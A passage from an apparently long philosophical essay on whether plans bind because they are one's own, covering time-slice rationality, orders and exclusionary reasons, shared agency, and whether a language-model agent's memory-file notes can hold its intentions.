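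Cases of temptation test the proposal. You resolve in the morning to have only one glass of wine at tonight's party. You know that at the party you will judge that several would be better, and that you will regret it tomorrow if you act on that judgment. In a 2009 book on the will, Richard Holton treats a resolution as an intention formed to withstand such inclinations. It works by keeping you from reconsidering, which is rational because your judgment at the party would be unreliable. Bratman, citing Sarah Paul, objects that people often do reconsider and still have only one glass. On his account, the aim of self-governance can bring their judgment back toward the resolution even then.

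That argument may prove too much, because the same end might also favor drinking Kavka's toxin. Bratman replies that after the party you would be glad you had kept your resolution, whereas after drinking the toxin you would regret having followed through. Since the plan includes how you will look back on it, drinking the toxin would put you in conflict with your later self.

Hinchman argues in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* that a plan should be tested by the regret you would feel in a future that makes sense from your present outlook, whether or not you expect that future to arrive. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will teach you to hate your parents, and you plan to spend a loving week with them first. You expect to regret that week for the rest of your life. Bratman's test, which relies on expected regret, implies that you can no more form this plan than you can form the intention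 to drink the toxin, but clearly you can form it.

Hinchman's "trust-regret" also has a different object, since it is regret at having trusted your earlier decision. Relying on a plan isn't foolish just because bad luck makes it turn out badly. Trust-regret also has to be fair, so you should not feel it over something your earlier self could not have foreseen. When you intend something, you in effect invite your later self to trust you. The same kind of trust exists between people. If a colleague takes your arm and proposes a tour of the building, and you later discover that the tour was part of a scheme, you regret having let that person's plan become yours.

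### Why a plan feels binding

The theory of trust implies that people follow their plans because they have some confidence in the person who made them. O'Brien gives a counterexample in *The Subjective Authority of Intention*. A woman goes to the pub at lunchtime, although she thinks she shouldn't, and on the way she thinks she *must* stop at a cash machine. She does not believe that she decided well, yet she still seems bound by her plan. Hinchman can explain part of this. He allows that an addict who has resolved to quit may also have a stable plan to buy drugs, supported by a rationalized picture of how he will look back on it. The woman in O'Brien's case seems to have no such picture.

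O'Brien studies this felt demand, which she calls subjective authority, and leaves open whether it is justified. She doubts that it comes from valuing coordination, knowledge or self-trust, because a simple, unreflective planner could feel it without ever having considered them. It also can't come from a dislike of wasted effort, because someone who intends to do a PhD feels the demand before putting in any effort.

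O'Brien's own explanation starts from two women who seem to intend to make a Christmas cake and read *War and Peace*, but do neither. One chides herself and cancels her streaming subscriptions, while the other feels no inclination to criticize herself and changes nothing. O'Brien doubts that the second woman ever intended to do these things. On her view, someone who intends to do something holds herself to a standard, so that she counts herself a failure as an agent if she doesn't do it even though she could have and had found no good reason against it. One might object that the first woman just cares more about cake. O'Brien replies that the first woman might still fault herself on learning that nobody would have eaten it.

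O'Brien concedes that the sense of failure could be an illusion, and that the cake could be the only loss. So even if an agent treated its own notes as binding in this way, they might not be. Her account also ties the feeling to intending a plan, whoever thought of it first. Someone who takes up a friend's suggestion to read *War and Peace* will be as annoyed with themselves for not having read it by December as they would be if the idea had been their own.

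### Time-slice rationality

Bratman and Hinchman both assume that a person stands in a special relation to their own past decisions. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, denies it. A time-slice is a person as they are at one time, and on his view the relation between two time-slices of one person is, for judging rationality, no different in kind from the relation between two people. He defends two claims:

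- Synchronicity: the attitudes you ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Sarah Moss defended a similar view in 2015. She holds that what is rational for you to do or believe at a time depends entirely on your mental states at that time, and that facts about whether you are rational over a longer period follow from these.

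Hedden holds that people with identical evidence ought to agree, just as one person ought to keep the same view while his evidence stays the same. He considers Fickle Frank, a physicist who accepts three different interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and lunch without learning anything new. Frank looks irrational, but a dozen physicists at a conference who each accept a different interpretation do not. This contrast seems to count against Hedden, because it suggests that people must agree with themselves in a way that they need not agree with others. Hedden replies that the physicists presumably have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day.

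#### Two arguments for the view

The first argument uses puzzles about personal identity. A woman steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans and destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either is the same person as the woman in New York. But if Lefty learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence without settling who she is. So, Hedden argues, the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity at all. The puzzle is less far-fetched for software, since a developer could load one memory file into two sessions running at the same time.

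A defender of norms across time could replace identity with psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories and other mental states that links a person to their past. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and he doubts that anyone can write a precise rule for how much a partly continuous past self should constrain a present one. He also asks why continuity should matter to belief, since the fact that some past person was continuous with you is not normally evidence about, for example, physics.

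His second argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from your own perspective, and that your perspective consists of your present mental states. Your past can affect what you ought to think only by affecting those states, for example by leaving a memory.

Both arguments are mainly against conditionalization, a standard rule for changing one's beliefs. If *P*<sub>0</sub> gives your degrees of belief before you learn *E*, and *P*<sub>1</sub> gives them afterwards, then the rule is *P*<sub>1</sub>(*H*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(*H* | *E*). This rule lets an old mistake persist. Suppose, for example, that the evidence at the start supports a 20% chance that the new date library misreads old dates. A test then fails, which had an 80% chance of happening if the library misreads dates and a 20% chance if it does not. In 100 such situations, the library would misread dates in 20,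 and the test would fail in 16 of those. The library would work properly in the other 80, and the test would fail in 16 of those too. After a failure, the chance that the library misreads dates is therefore 50%.

Another programmer starts out 50% confident that the library is faulty, for no good reason. The same calculation gives 40 failures with a faulty library and 10 with a good one, so by conditionalization the programmer should move to 80%. Under Hedden's replacement rule, the programmer's earlier opinion doesn't matter. The programmer should start from the degrees of belief that are rational before any evidence and apply all the evidence they now have, which gives 50%. The programmer has no more reason to rely on the groundless starting point than the man at the gate has to follow his decision to cross the lake.

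#### From beliefs to plans

Hedden extended the theory to action in his book *Reasons without Persons*. In his *Summary* (2017), he writes that how you are at other times "plays no special role" in what rationality requires of you now. Lenman (2017) reports in *Reasons without Humans* that, on this view, having stable intentions is like having a good memory, which is good to have but not irrational to lack.

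The theory does not free people from the intentions they still have. If the traveller still intends to take the 9:40, that intention is a present mental state and can conflict with his other present plans. An intention he had yesterday and has since lost, or one he knows of only from a note, has no special standing. His own note to take the 9:40 deserves as much weight as the same note from a friend who read the same timetable with the same care and knew what the traveller wanted from the journey. If the traveller had also checked for engineering works and the friend had not, his own note deserves more weight because he knew more when he wrote it.

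The same reasoning would apply to the date-code line. Who wrote it matters in case A because an earlier session had read the program and worked out which repairs depended on which, and in case B because the user may know that a colleague is editing the report page. Authorship is evidence of what the writer knew, so it should no longer matter to the agent once the agent has that information from another source.

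#### Objections

The view permits behavior that looks foolish. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) describes someone who pays a nickel to exchange a banana for an apple and then another nickel to exchange them back. Lenman retells the case of a Russian nobleman who gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age. The gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather have kept all the money than have made both gifts. Hedden answers that the "ought" of rationality applies to single actions, not to sequences of them. On this view, each gift was rational when the nobleman made it, and making both was unfortunate but not irrational.

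Doody tries to explain why such cases nevertheless strike us as irrational, using two imaginary game shows. In the first, one box holds a skiing holiday and another a beach holiday, and you know which is which. You put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then choose a box to keep. You prefer the beach. If *p* is the chance that you will change your mind before choosing, you will get the voucher with probability 1 − *p* if you put it in the beach box and *p* if you put it in the skiing box, so the beach box is the better bet whenever *p* is below one half. You put the voucher there, suddenly fancy skiing, and take the skiing box. In the second show, you do not know which holiday is where, but a roll of a die makes it five-sixths likely that the one you prefer is in box B. You put the voucher in B, but your preferred holiday turns out to be in box A, so you take A.

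You lose $50 both times, but only the first loss seems irrational. Doody argues that this is because in the first show you could have hidden your change of mind by taking the beach holiday, but didn't. People have a standing desire for a flattering and plausible story about themselves, and acting against that desire is an ordinary mistake about means and ends at a single time. This would explain why there seems to be a norm across time when there isn't one. It would also mean that a person's pull toward an old plan depends on whether they think the plan was theirs, since the story is about them.

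Doody distinguishes the rule "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" from the rule "Follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday." The first depends on the past, while the second depends only on a present belief and so is compatible with Synchronicity. In case C, where a false label presents the user's line as the agent's own, an agent that believed the label would be bound by the second rule but not the first. Hedden would reject both, because even the second treats beliefs about one's own past plans differently from beliefs about other people's, which Impartiality rules out.

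Podgorski (2016) attacks the other half of Hedden's theory in *A Reply to the Synchronist*. He argues that some norms govern processes that take time, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not undermine these norms. Hedden responded in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that there may be requirements on reasoning, provided that they derive from more basic requirements on attitudes at a single time. Podgorski accepts Impartiality, however, so his defense of norms across time gives a person's own plans no special standing.

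Partial plans pose a more direct challenge. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one norm for reasoning over time, a norm of filling in the details of one's incomplete plans. He also considers whether a norm that applies at a single time could replace it. A time-slice theorist could say that someone is incoherent at a given moment if they still intend to fly on Sunday and believe this is their last chance to book a cab, but do not settle on one. That would cover decisions made at the deadline but not the sensible planning that people do well before it.

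Lenman objects that the theory leaves out how people arrive at their attitudes. He imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms beliefs and makes decisions at random and happens to get every one right. At each moment she has the attitudes that Hedden's principles require, but she is surely not rational. Hedden could answer that she has the right attitudes on the wrong basis, and he treats the basis of attitudes as a further, less fundamental question. Lenman adds that the aims of action extend over time even if the aims of belief do not. Aristotle, for instance, thought of a good life as a condition that nobody could have for just a moment.

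That last point seems to me the weakness in extending the theory from beliefs to plans. Hedden asked why continuity with a past self should matter to what is true. That question has no obvious answer, but the parallel question about plans does, because people want to finish books and keep appointments, and these take more than one time-slice. His answer to Fickle Frank doesn't carry over to plans either, because it relied on the evidence supporting only one set of beliefs, and a traveller's evidence and preferences can permit two trains equally. If he switches between them all morning and loses nothing by it, he is never irrational according to the theory. Hedden can accept this, and it is easy to accept for trains but harder for Sartre's young man.

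### Where authorship matters

These positions differ on whether it matters that the agent itself made the plan. The table covers only that question and leaves out any reason an agent may have to follow an instruction because of who issued it.

| Position | Does it matter that the plan was one's own? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman on self-governance | In itself | Keeping the plan connects the agent's own intentions over time |
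| Holton on resolutions | In itself | A doctor's advice to have one glass is not a resolution until the patient makes it one |
| Hinchman on trust | In itself | The agent answers to itself for having relied on its earlier decision |
| O'Brien on felt authority | In itself, for the feeling only | The agent has set itself a standard, which may or may not have real force |
| Time-slice rationality | Only as evidence | The author's identity helps show what the author knew |
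| Cognitivism | Only as evidence | A past decision helps show what the agent will do, as an order does if the agent usually obeys |
| Broome on coherence | No | An intention makes demands while the agent has it, whoever first proposed the plan |
| Tenenbaum on extended action | No | What counts is whether the agent is taking sufficient means to an end it still has |
| Raz and Kolodny | No | Only the reasons for the act itself count, and making a plan adds none |

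## How orders, advice and other people's plans bind

If other people's plans lack the force of one's own, this must be true of orders as well as suggestions, and orders are the harder case. A friend's suggestion to fly to Boston has no effect on a traveller's plans until the traveller accepts it, but a pilot who hears a controller say "hold short of the runway" does not treat this as a suggestion to consider.

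### Suggestions, advice, requests and orders

Suppose Maria works for a town council and is deciding how to spend her week. Someone could bring up an unwritten report on flood defenses in several ways.

| What the speaker does | What the speaker says | What the speaker wants from Maria's own deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | "You could write the flood report" | She considers one more option |
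| Advises | "Start it now, because the river data takes days" | She takes the speaker's judgment as evidence about reasons she already has |
| Requests | "Could you finish it by Friday, as a favor?" | She counts the request itself as a reason and weighs it against others |
| Orders | "Finish it by Friday" | She treats the question of whether to do it as settled |

Philosophers dispute whether a request adds a reason. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, Enoch (2011) distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason. You can point out a reason they already have. You can change the facts so that an existing reason applies, as when a grocer raises the price of milk and so gives customers who need to save money a reason to buy less. Or you can simply ask. If a friend asks you to read a draft, you now have a reason to read it that you lacked before.

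Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, denies that a request creates a new reason. On this view, someone who asks for the salt only informs you that they want it, and you already had reason to help. *How Requests Create Reasons* takes a position between these two, arguing that people already have duties that leave some things open, and that a request makes such a duty specific. On all three views, Maria can still turn down the favor because she has too much else to do. If her manager has ordered the report, she can't refuse so easily.

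### Hart and Raz on the force of an order

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this difference in a 1982 essay, published in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997). Suppose a sergeant tells a recruit to face the wall, then to fold a blanket, then to run around the yard. These acts have no merit in common, but the recruit has the same reason for each, which is that the sergeant ordered it. Hart called such a reason content-independent. He also called it peremptory, because the sergeant wants the order to replace the recruit's own deliberation about whether to face the wall. A request can be content-independent too, since a friend can ask for many different things, but it is not peremptory.

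Hart's student Joseph Raz gave a more exact account in *Practical Reason and Norms* (Raz 1999, first published in 1975). He starts from ordinary reasons, which count for or against doing something. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on some of these reasons. In Raz's example, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier good arguments for disobeying. The soldier admits that the friend may be right, but thinks that an order is an order and that he should not act on those arguments.

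Some invented numbers show how excluding a reason differs from outweighing it. Suppose a soldier's reasons for holding a position are worth 4 units. The danger of staying counts 5 units in favor of leaving, and the chance to help a family nearby adds 1, so leaving wins by 6 to 4. A general then orders the soldier to stay. If the order adds 3 units in favor of staying, staying wins by 7 to 6. If the order instead excludes the soldier's own danger, staying wins by 4 to 1. If the danger then doubles to 10 units, leaving wins by 11 to 7 under the first order, but staying still wins by 4 to 1 under the second.

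Raz thinks that decisions exclude reasons in the same way. In an example from Hatzistavrou, someone who has decided to go to the theater on Monday has a reason not to act on a wish to watch that evening's football match. Raz says that a person who has decided stops looking for arguments and declines to listen when others offer them. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes Raz's 1989 list of things that exclusionary reasons help us understand, which includes decisions, promises, orders and authority. The theatergoer and the soldier with the van have both stopped weighing certain considerations, although only the theatergoer made the decision.

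Raz says that exclusionary reasons bar people only from acting on certain considerations, so the soldier may still think about them. Hatzistavrou argues that sound decisions, good personal rules and legitimate orders also give people a reason not to reconsider. This brings Raz's view close to Bratman's norm of stability and extends that norm to orders.

Raz holds that a decision excludes reasons only if the person was justified in making it, so deciding to drive across thin ice gives a man no reason to ignore the danger. An order does so only if the person giving it has legitimate authority. Roughly, a general has it if the soldier is more likely to do what he has most reason to do by following the general than by using his own judgment, and if it isn't more important that he decide for himself. Raz's account gives decisions more force than his later scepticism about coherence might suggest,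 but the two views can fit together if a decision gets its force from the reasons that justified making it.

Critics doubt that anything excludes reasons as Raz describes. If the danger grew until the soldier was certain to die for nothing, almost anyone would say he could leave. Raz can reply that an order excludes only some reasons. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* objects that limited exclusion looks the same as weight, while unlimited exclusion is extremely hard to find. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. These critics may be right, but their objection doesn't distinguish one's own plans from other people's. If an order is only a heavy reason, the same argument suggests that a decision is at most a heavy reason too.

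Still, people resent orders in a way they do not resent their own decisions. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, notes that people have often found orders an affront to their liberty, and doubts that pointing to the commander's greater wisdom would entirely remove the offence. Raz himself conceded that obeying someone involves more than not deciding for oneself, because it subjects one's will to theirs. Someone who acts on Thursday on a decision they made on Monday is not deciding on Thursday either, but there is nobody else for them to resent.

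### Roth on acting on someone else's intention

A person can act on someone else's plan without obeying them. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues that when people do something together, such as going for a walk, one of them can act *directly* on the other's intention.

Suppose Lisa intends her brother to go to the store, and tells him so. On the view Roth calls individualism, he can act on her intention only by "re-issuing" it, which means settling for himself that he will go. Roth compares this with how people treat their own earlier decisions. If someone who decided on Monday to go shopping on Thursday had to decide again on Thursday, Monday's decision would have settled nothing. Normally the person remembers the decision and acts on it.

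Roth thinks talking can pass an intention from one person to another, much as memory passes it from Monday to Thursday. Lisa's brother ends up intending to go to the store, but he has not weighed whether to go. If someone asks him what the shopping is for, he may soon have to refer them to Lisa. He is entitled to rely on her reasoning, as he would be to rely on his own from Monday, unless he has grounds to doubt it. For example, if she tells him to do something crazy, he will stop and think.

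Roth also describes an accident where a stranger tells a bystander to call an ambulance, and the bystander does. An individualist can object that the bystander already intended to help in emergencies and believed the stranger could see what was needed. That would explain the call without any intention passing between them.

Roth replies that prior consent cannot explain every case. Suppose you agree to let a friend who knows modern art plan your day at a museum, but the museum is hopelessly crowded when you arrive. You agreed only to follow your friend's lead at the museum, and nobody could have listed every reasonable change of plan in advance. Yet it seems natural for your friend to choose somewhere else and for you to go along.

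The individualist can answer that you implicitly agreed to reasonable changes, and probably explains the ambulance case better too. But both sides accept that the bystander who calls intends to call, and disagree only about whether the bystander had to settle the matter again first.

Another worry is that settling what a partner will do seems to compromise the partner's autonomy. Roth (2014) returns to this problem in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*. The earlier paper already gives part of the answer, since the partner there follows the other's intention by default but can easily decide not to.

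### Shapiro on plans that officials make

In *Massively Shared Agency*, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2011) extends Bratman's theory to groups in which some people give orders. He imagines friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip they failed to coordinate in storms, and they lost time because nobody much minded whether they stopped in Maine. This time they appoint a captain. When she orders the crew to head for Maine, she intends each of them to adopt this as a sub-plan and to revise any plans that conflict with it. They formed an intention to do so when they accepted her as captain, so a sailor who ignores the order acts against his own intention.

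Shapiro doesn't think this makes every order worth following. A gang of bank robbers can accept a leader in the same way, and a robber who ignores the leader's orders is inconsistent if he still intends to defer. But he had no good reason to take part in the robbery, and he can remove the inconsistency by leaving the gang.

People can also follow a plan without caring what it is for. In another of Shapiro's examples, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them, then has Baker scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway. Baker intends to scrape, but he has never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and stays, they will have painted it together by following a shared plan. Shapiro thinks that large organizations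 depend on people like Baker, and that planners must give them detailed instructions because they won't fill gaps in the plan themselves.

Shapiro's *Legality* (2011) applies this approach to law. Its central claim, as Celano (2012) describes it in *Law, Plans and Practical Rationality*, is that laws are plans that officials make for a community. Like a plan to catch a flight, laws save people from working everything out from scratch and leave details for someone to fill in later. The officials share a plan that determines who may make rules for whom. Ordinary citizens are subject to the rules whether or not they accept that plan.

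Celano asks whose practical reasoning these plans are supposed to guide. In Bratman's theory, the pressure to be consistent and to find means falls on the person who has the plan. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only where there are cameras has adopted a plan to avoid fines, but not a plan to drive at thirty miles an hour. If she speeds on a road with no cameras, she breaks the law, but her intentions don't conflict.

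Shapiro concedes in *Massively Shared Agency* that authority may not rationally bind someone who is not committed to the shared plan. This seems to limit what the theory can show about law. A plan that officials make for the driver gives them a basis for fining her, but the norms of planning do not bind her to it until she adopts it.

### Adoption

An order the recipient hasn't accepted has no more force as a plan than the friend's suggestion about Boston, even if the recipient ought to accept it. As Hubbs argued, accepting an order already involves intending to carry it out.

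Suppose Maria's manager tells her on Monday to finish the flood report by Friday noon, and she accepts. She works out that she needs the river data by Wednesday. She turns down a meeting on Friday morning and does not ask herself every day whether the report is worth writing. Her plan to finish the report plays the roles that Bratman gives to intentions, just as it would if the report had been her own idea.

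People can also have ideas of their own that they haven't adopted as plans. A novelist can jot down three possible endings without yet intending to use any of them. If an editor then recommends a fourth and the novelist decides to use it, that ending guides the next month's work. The main contrast is therefore between plans that someone has adopted and plans they have not yet adopted, whoever thought of them.

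How much thought a person needs to adopt someone else's plan depends on what they have already settled. The traveller might consider the trip to Boston for a week. The sailors did most of their thinking when they accepted the captain, so each order becomes a sub-plan almost as soon as they hear it. They still have to adopt the order, which would become obvious if she told them to steer onto the rocks.

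### What adoption leaves unchanged

Once Maria has adopted the plan to write the report, it matters in other ways that her manager assigned it. If she had set herself the task, she could drop it on Wednesday for something better. But the assignment stands even if she stops intending to write the report, so she ought to ask before dropping it. Her manager can cancel it without asking her. Who may cancel a plan without anyone else's permission is therefore a good test of whose plan it is.

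The test identifies who has authority over a plan, and that may not be the person who devised it. Shapiro points out that a new president does not have to renew each of the last president's orders. They stay in force until someone with the power to repeal them does so, and that person may have had no part in making them.

If Maria misses the deadline, she also lets her manager down, whereas with a plan of her own she might have let down only herself. Roth uses an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up. A passer-by may think him rude, but Sue can complain to him as someone he was walking with. Sue is also committed to Jack, and would let him down by dawdling until they could no longer walk together. Similarly, a manager who orders a report and then withholds the river data has let Maria down. On the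 time-slice view of rationality, the manager's order and Maria's own plans differ less, because her Monday self is in much the same position as another person.

The two kinds of plan can also work differently when their purpose disappears. Suppose the report was for a public meeting, and the council cancels the meeting. If Maria had decided to write it only for that meeting, she could drop the plan at once. If she is following an order and knows what it was for, she can guess that her manager no longer wants the report, though she should probably check. If she does not know, she will have no reason to connect the news with the report and will carry on writing.

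Baker is in a similar position at the house. If Abel sold it and stopped caring about the paint, Baker could keep scraping until someone told him to stop, without making any mistake in his own planning. Roth suggests that if new circumstances undermine the reasoning of the person who gave the order, and that person is unavailable to revise the plan, their authority may be blocked, in which case the recipient has to reconsider what to do.

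In case A, the agent is free to change the order of work, though the user can still overrule it. Adopting the line about the date code therefore does not give the agent in case B the same freedom. Subject to the product's ranking of instructions, an agent in B that drops the plan without asking lets the user down. If the user wrote the line because a colleague was editing the report page, and the colleague finishes early, the line no longer serves its purpose, but an agent that has only the line cannot know this. Roth allows that people may act on someone else's intention without realizing it. An agent in B could likewise mistake the user's plan for its own, follow it perfectly for hours, and then wrongly drop it.

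## Whether a written note can hold an intention

Case A is harder than it has looked. The agent wrote the line itself, but the session in which it chose the order of work is over. When a person writes "dentist, Thursday, 3 p.m." in a diary, we normally think that the person has the intention and the diary only helps them remember it. The agent in case A has no memory of its decision apart from the line, so either the line already holds the agent's intention or the agent has none until it opens the file.

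### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a note can be part of someone's mind is about beliefs. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, recalls the address, and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory.

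Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had a belief about the address itself before he looked it up. A critic might say that he believed only that the address was in his notebook. They answer that this puts "one step too many" into every explanation of what Otto does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and therefore walks there. Only the notebooks differ, so in their view the notebooks account for the difference in belief.

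They list four features that make Otto a clear case:

- Constant use: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts an entry as soon as he retrieves it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and the entry is there because he did.

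The date-code line could have all of these features except past endorsement, whoever wrote it. A standing instruction can make the agent check its memory before every job, and opening the file takes only a couple of steps. Whether the agent accepts the line depends on its training and on how the software presents the file, and both are the same in A and B.

The two cases differ in whether the agent had already accepted the plan. In A, an earlier session decided on the order of work and wrote the line as a result, leaving aside whether a model does anything consciously. In B, the agent had never accepted the plan before it read the line.

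Clark and Chalmers call this condition arguable, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In a footnote, they observe that the condition seems to make a person's history part of what the person now believes. They suggest that one could remove history from the test, or keep it as long as present features matter most. They also ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, and give no firm answer.

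Both choices cause problems. Suppose a prankster changes 53rd Street to 51st in Otto's notebook while he is asleep. Without the condition, Otto wakes up with a belief he has never considered. With the condition, he doesn't have the belief until he reads the entry, even though he will look it up and walk to 51st Street just as Twin Otto does. The second result is awkward for a theory on which something counts as a belief because of the role it plays.

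Other critics accept that the role is what matters but deny that a notebook plays it. Popple (2026) argues in *The Write Kind of Memory* that human memory reconstructs what it stores and regulates its own reliability, and that Otto's notebook does neither. If Inga hears that the museum is moving, for example, she may start to doubt the address she remembers, while Otto's entry stays the same until he edits it.

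Clark and Chalmers argue mainly about beliefs, though they suggest in passing that a regular customer's waiter might hold some of the customer's desires. Their argument is harder to extend to plans. To believe an address in his notebook, Otto only has to accept it as true. But if the notebook contains "visit the museum on Tuesday", he could accept that he once wrote this and meant it, and still wonder whether to go.

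### Remembering a commitment

A person can remember deciding at the age of seven to become an astronaut without still intending to become one. Remembering a decision is different from still being committed to it. Grünbaum argues in *Memory and Commitment to Do* that people need a special kind of memory for commitments. Someone who stops for lunch halfway through assembling Ikea furniture can go back to it without deciding again whether to build it, so they must have retained the commitment as well as the information about what they were doing.

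Grünbaum illustrates life without this kind of memory with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new long-term memories and relies on notes. When Shelby finds the message "Find him and kill him", he cannot tell whether it records something he intends, something he has already done, or an order for somebody else. Grünbaum then imagines moving the notes inside Shelby's brain. Shelby would still have to assess the sentences he retrieved as messages, so the objection doesn't depend on the notebook being outside the head.

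If every retrieval gives the person a message to assess, Grünbaum continues, they are invited to reconsider each time, and an intention that someone keeps reconsidering is no longer stable. He concludes that calendars and reminders would not be enough for someone with no inner memory for commitments. On his account, remembering an intention means that a dormant commitment becomes active again, without the person first having to learn that they have it.

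Grünbaum, Oren and Kyllingsbæk (2021), in *A new cognitive model of long-term memory for intentions*, mathematically model how people retrieve intentions, as a partly random race between those in long-term memory that might be relevant. Wu, in *Intention, Memory for Work and Working Memory*, also treats intention as a type of memory but focuses on working memory, the small store of what a person has in mind at the moment. A language-model agent's closest equivalent is probably the text in its context window. If Wu is right, a file the agent has not opened would be a poor candidate for an intention.

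A paper for a 2026 conference, *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, develops the argument with a case of temptation. Suppose a man has to make an unpleasant phone call before Friday. Each day he could put it off, although each delay adds to the risk that something will prevent it. People can decide to make such a call on Monday and then do so. Theories based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent always makes the choice that promises the most reward from that point on, treat memory as a source of information about the options. They can explain the early call in several ways:

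- The man did not really mind making it.
- The growing risk made delay too costly.
- He had rehearsed the steps until they formed a single unit.

The paper argues that none of these explanations is satisfactory and that the man must have retained a commitment. Risk seems to explain the call well enough when the risk is large. But if calling on Tuesday still looks slightly better on Monday, something other than a fresh comparison must make him call that day.

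Grünbaum's argument moves quickly from assessing a message to reconsidering a decision. Someone who finds "dentist, Thursday" in a diary may have to work out which Thursday it means, but doesn't need to reconsider whether to go. Shelby's trouble comes partly from how short his note is. If it recorded the date, the author, the reason and whether the job was done, he would have much less to work out.

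Grünbaum can reply that even a full note supplies only facts, and that Shelby still has to get from those facts to a commitment. A general intention is one way to do this. If Otto intends to do whatever his notebook lists for the day, an entry gives him a specific intention without a new decision, much as an order does for a sailor who has accepted a captain's authority. But this general intention cannot exist only as a notebook entry, because Otto would then need a further reason to follow that entry. Grünbaum therefore seems right that text cannot supply the whole commitment, although the part the reader supplies may be very general.

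Training could make a language-model agent generally ready to carry out the plans in its memory file. That readiness would probably extend to anything in the file, including the line the user typed.

Even a slight tendency to reassess adds up when an agent has to reread its plan every session. If each rereading had a 5% chance of leading the agent to drop a sound plan, the plan's chance of surviving 20 sessions would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

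Human memory doesn't keep plans perfectly either. Another paper for the same conference, *Beyond Deliberation*, describes a woman who has decided on a career and never reconsiders it. After some months the plan no longer moves her as it did, because her disappointments have become more vivid in memory. Her plan may also have become more abstract, from a particular job to a kind of career, so that it now allows a similar job elsewhere that the old plan ruled out. The date-code line will keep its exact wording for years if nobody edits it, so in that respect a file can preserve a plan better than a brain can.

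### Reading an old diary

Even if the agent in case A treats its line as a message, it might have special grounds for trusting a message from itself. Barnett argues in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that people have no such grounds when they read their own old diaries.

Barnett's example is a detective who concludes from the clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. The next time he reports this conclusion, he does not think of the clues, but they are still his reasons for believing it. The chief of police, who has never seen the clues, can only rely on the detective's word. Years later, after forgetting the whole case, the detective finds Plum's name in his diary. Barnett holds that the detective is now in the same position as the chief.

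To support this, Barnett imagines that you find two entries in an old diary. You once believed one of them for good reasons and the other for bad ones, but you have forgotten both sets of reasons. Although the bad entry is your own fault, it would be irrational to accept one entry and reject the other, because nothing you now know favors either. If you had never lost the two beliefs, you would still have the bad reasons for one of them, so you could recognize that they are bad and give up that belief.

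Barnett explains the contrast with the principle that, roughly, a belief can be justified only by the reasons for which the person actually holds it. Memory normally preserves those reasons along with the belief. A forgotten diary gives the person a new reason, that they once wrote the belief down.

If the same holds for plans, Barnett's argument supports Hedden's view of the traveller's note about the train, and the agent in case A has no special reason to trust its own line. The agent also could not rationally trust the line in A but not the one in B, since neither line has a name on it.

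Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, but accepts that if it is, the case resembles memory and not testimony. In Barnett's version, Otto has also written down who told him the museum's address. If the notebook is part of his mind, that person's word can be Otto's reason for believing the address even when he doesn't look it up. Likewise, if a memory file is part of the agent, the agent could already have the reasons a log gives for putting the date code first, even before reading them.

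### Plans as text

Some philosophers argue that an agent's files are part of its mind. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) is mainly about whether anything can go well or badly for an AI system, but it begins with whether such systems have beliefs and desires. Its examples are the characters in the simulated town of *Generative Agents*. The software stores these characters' goals and daily plans alongside their experiences, and each plan shapes what a character does but can change during the day.

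According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the program makes a stored sentence a belief, a desire or a plan by giving it a particular role. The sentence "I am eating" might express a belief or a desire, depending on how it affects action. The program also selects which sentences the model sees, ranking them by importance, recency and relevance to the situation. A low-ranked plan may therefore have no effect, though people also forget what they intended to do.

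Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that several leading theories of mind support their conclusion. One character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and went around town inviting people and asking what they would like to do there. The character had a desire if having one means being disposed to bring something about, or if it means that the desire makes sense of one's behavior. If a desire has to be an inner representation that causes behavior, a stored English sentence seems to qualify.

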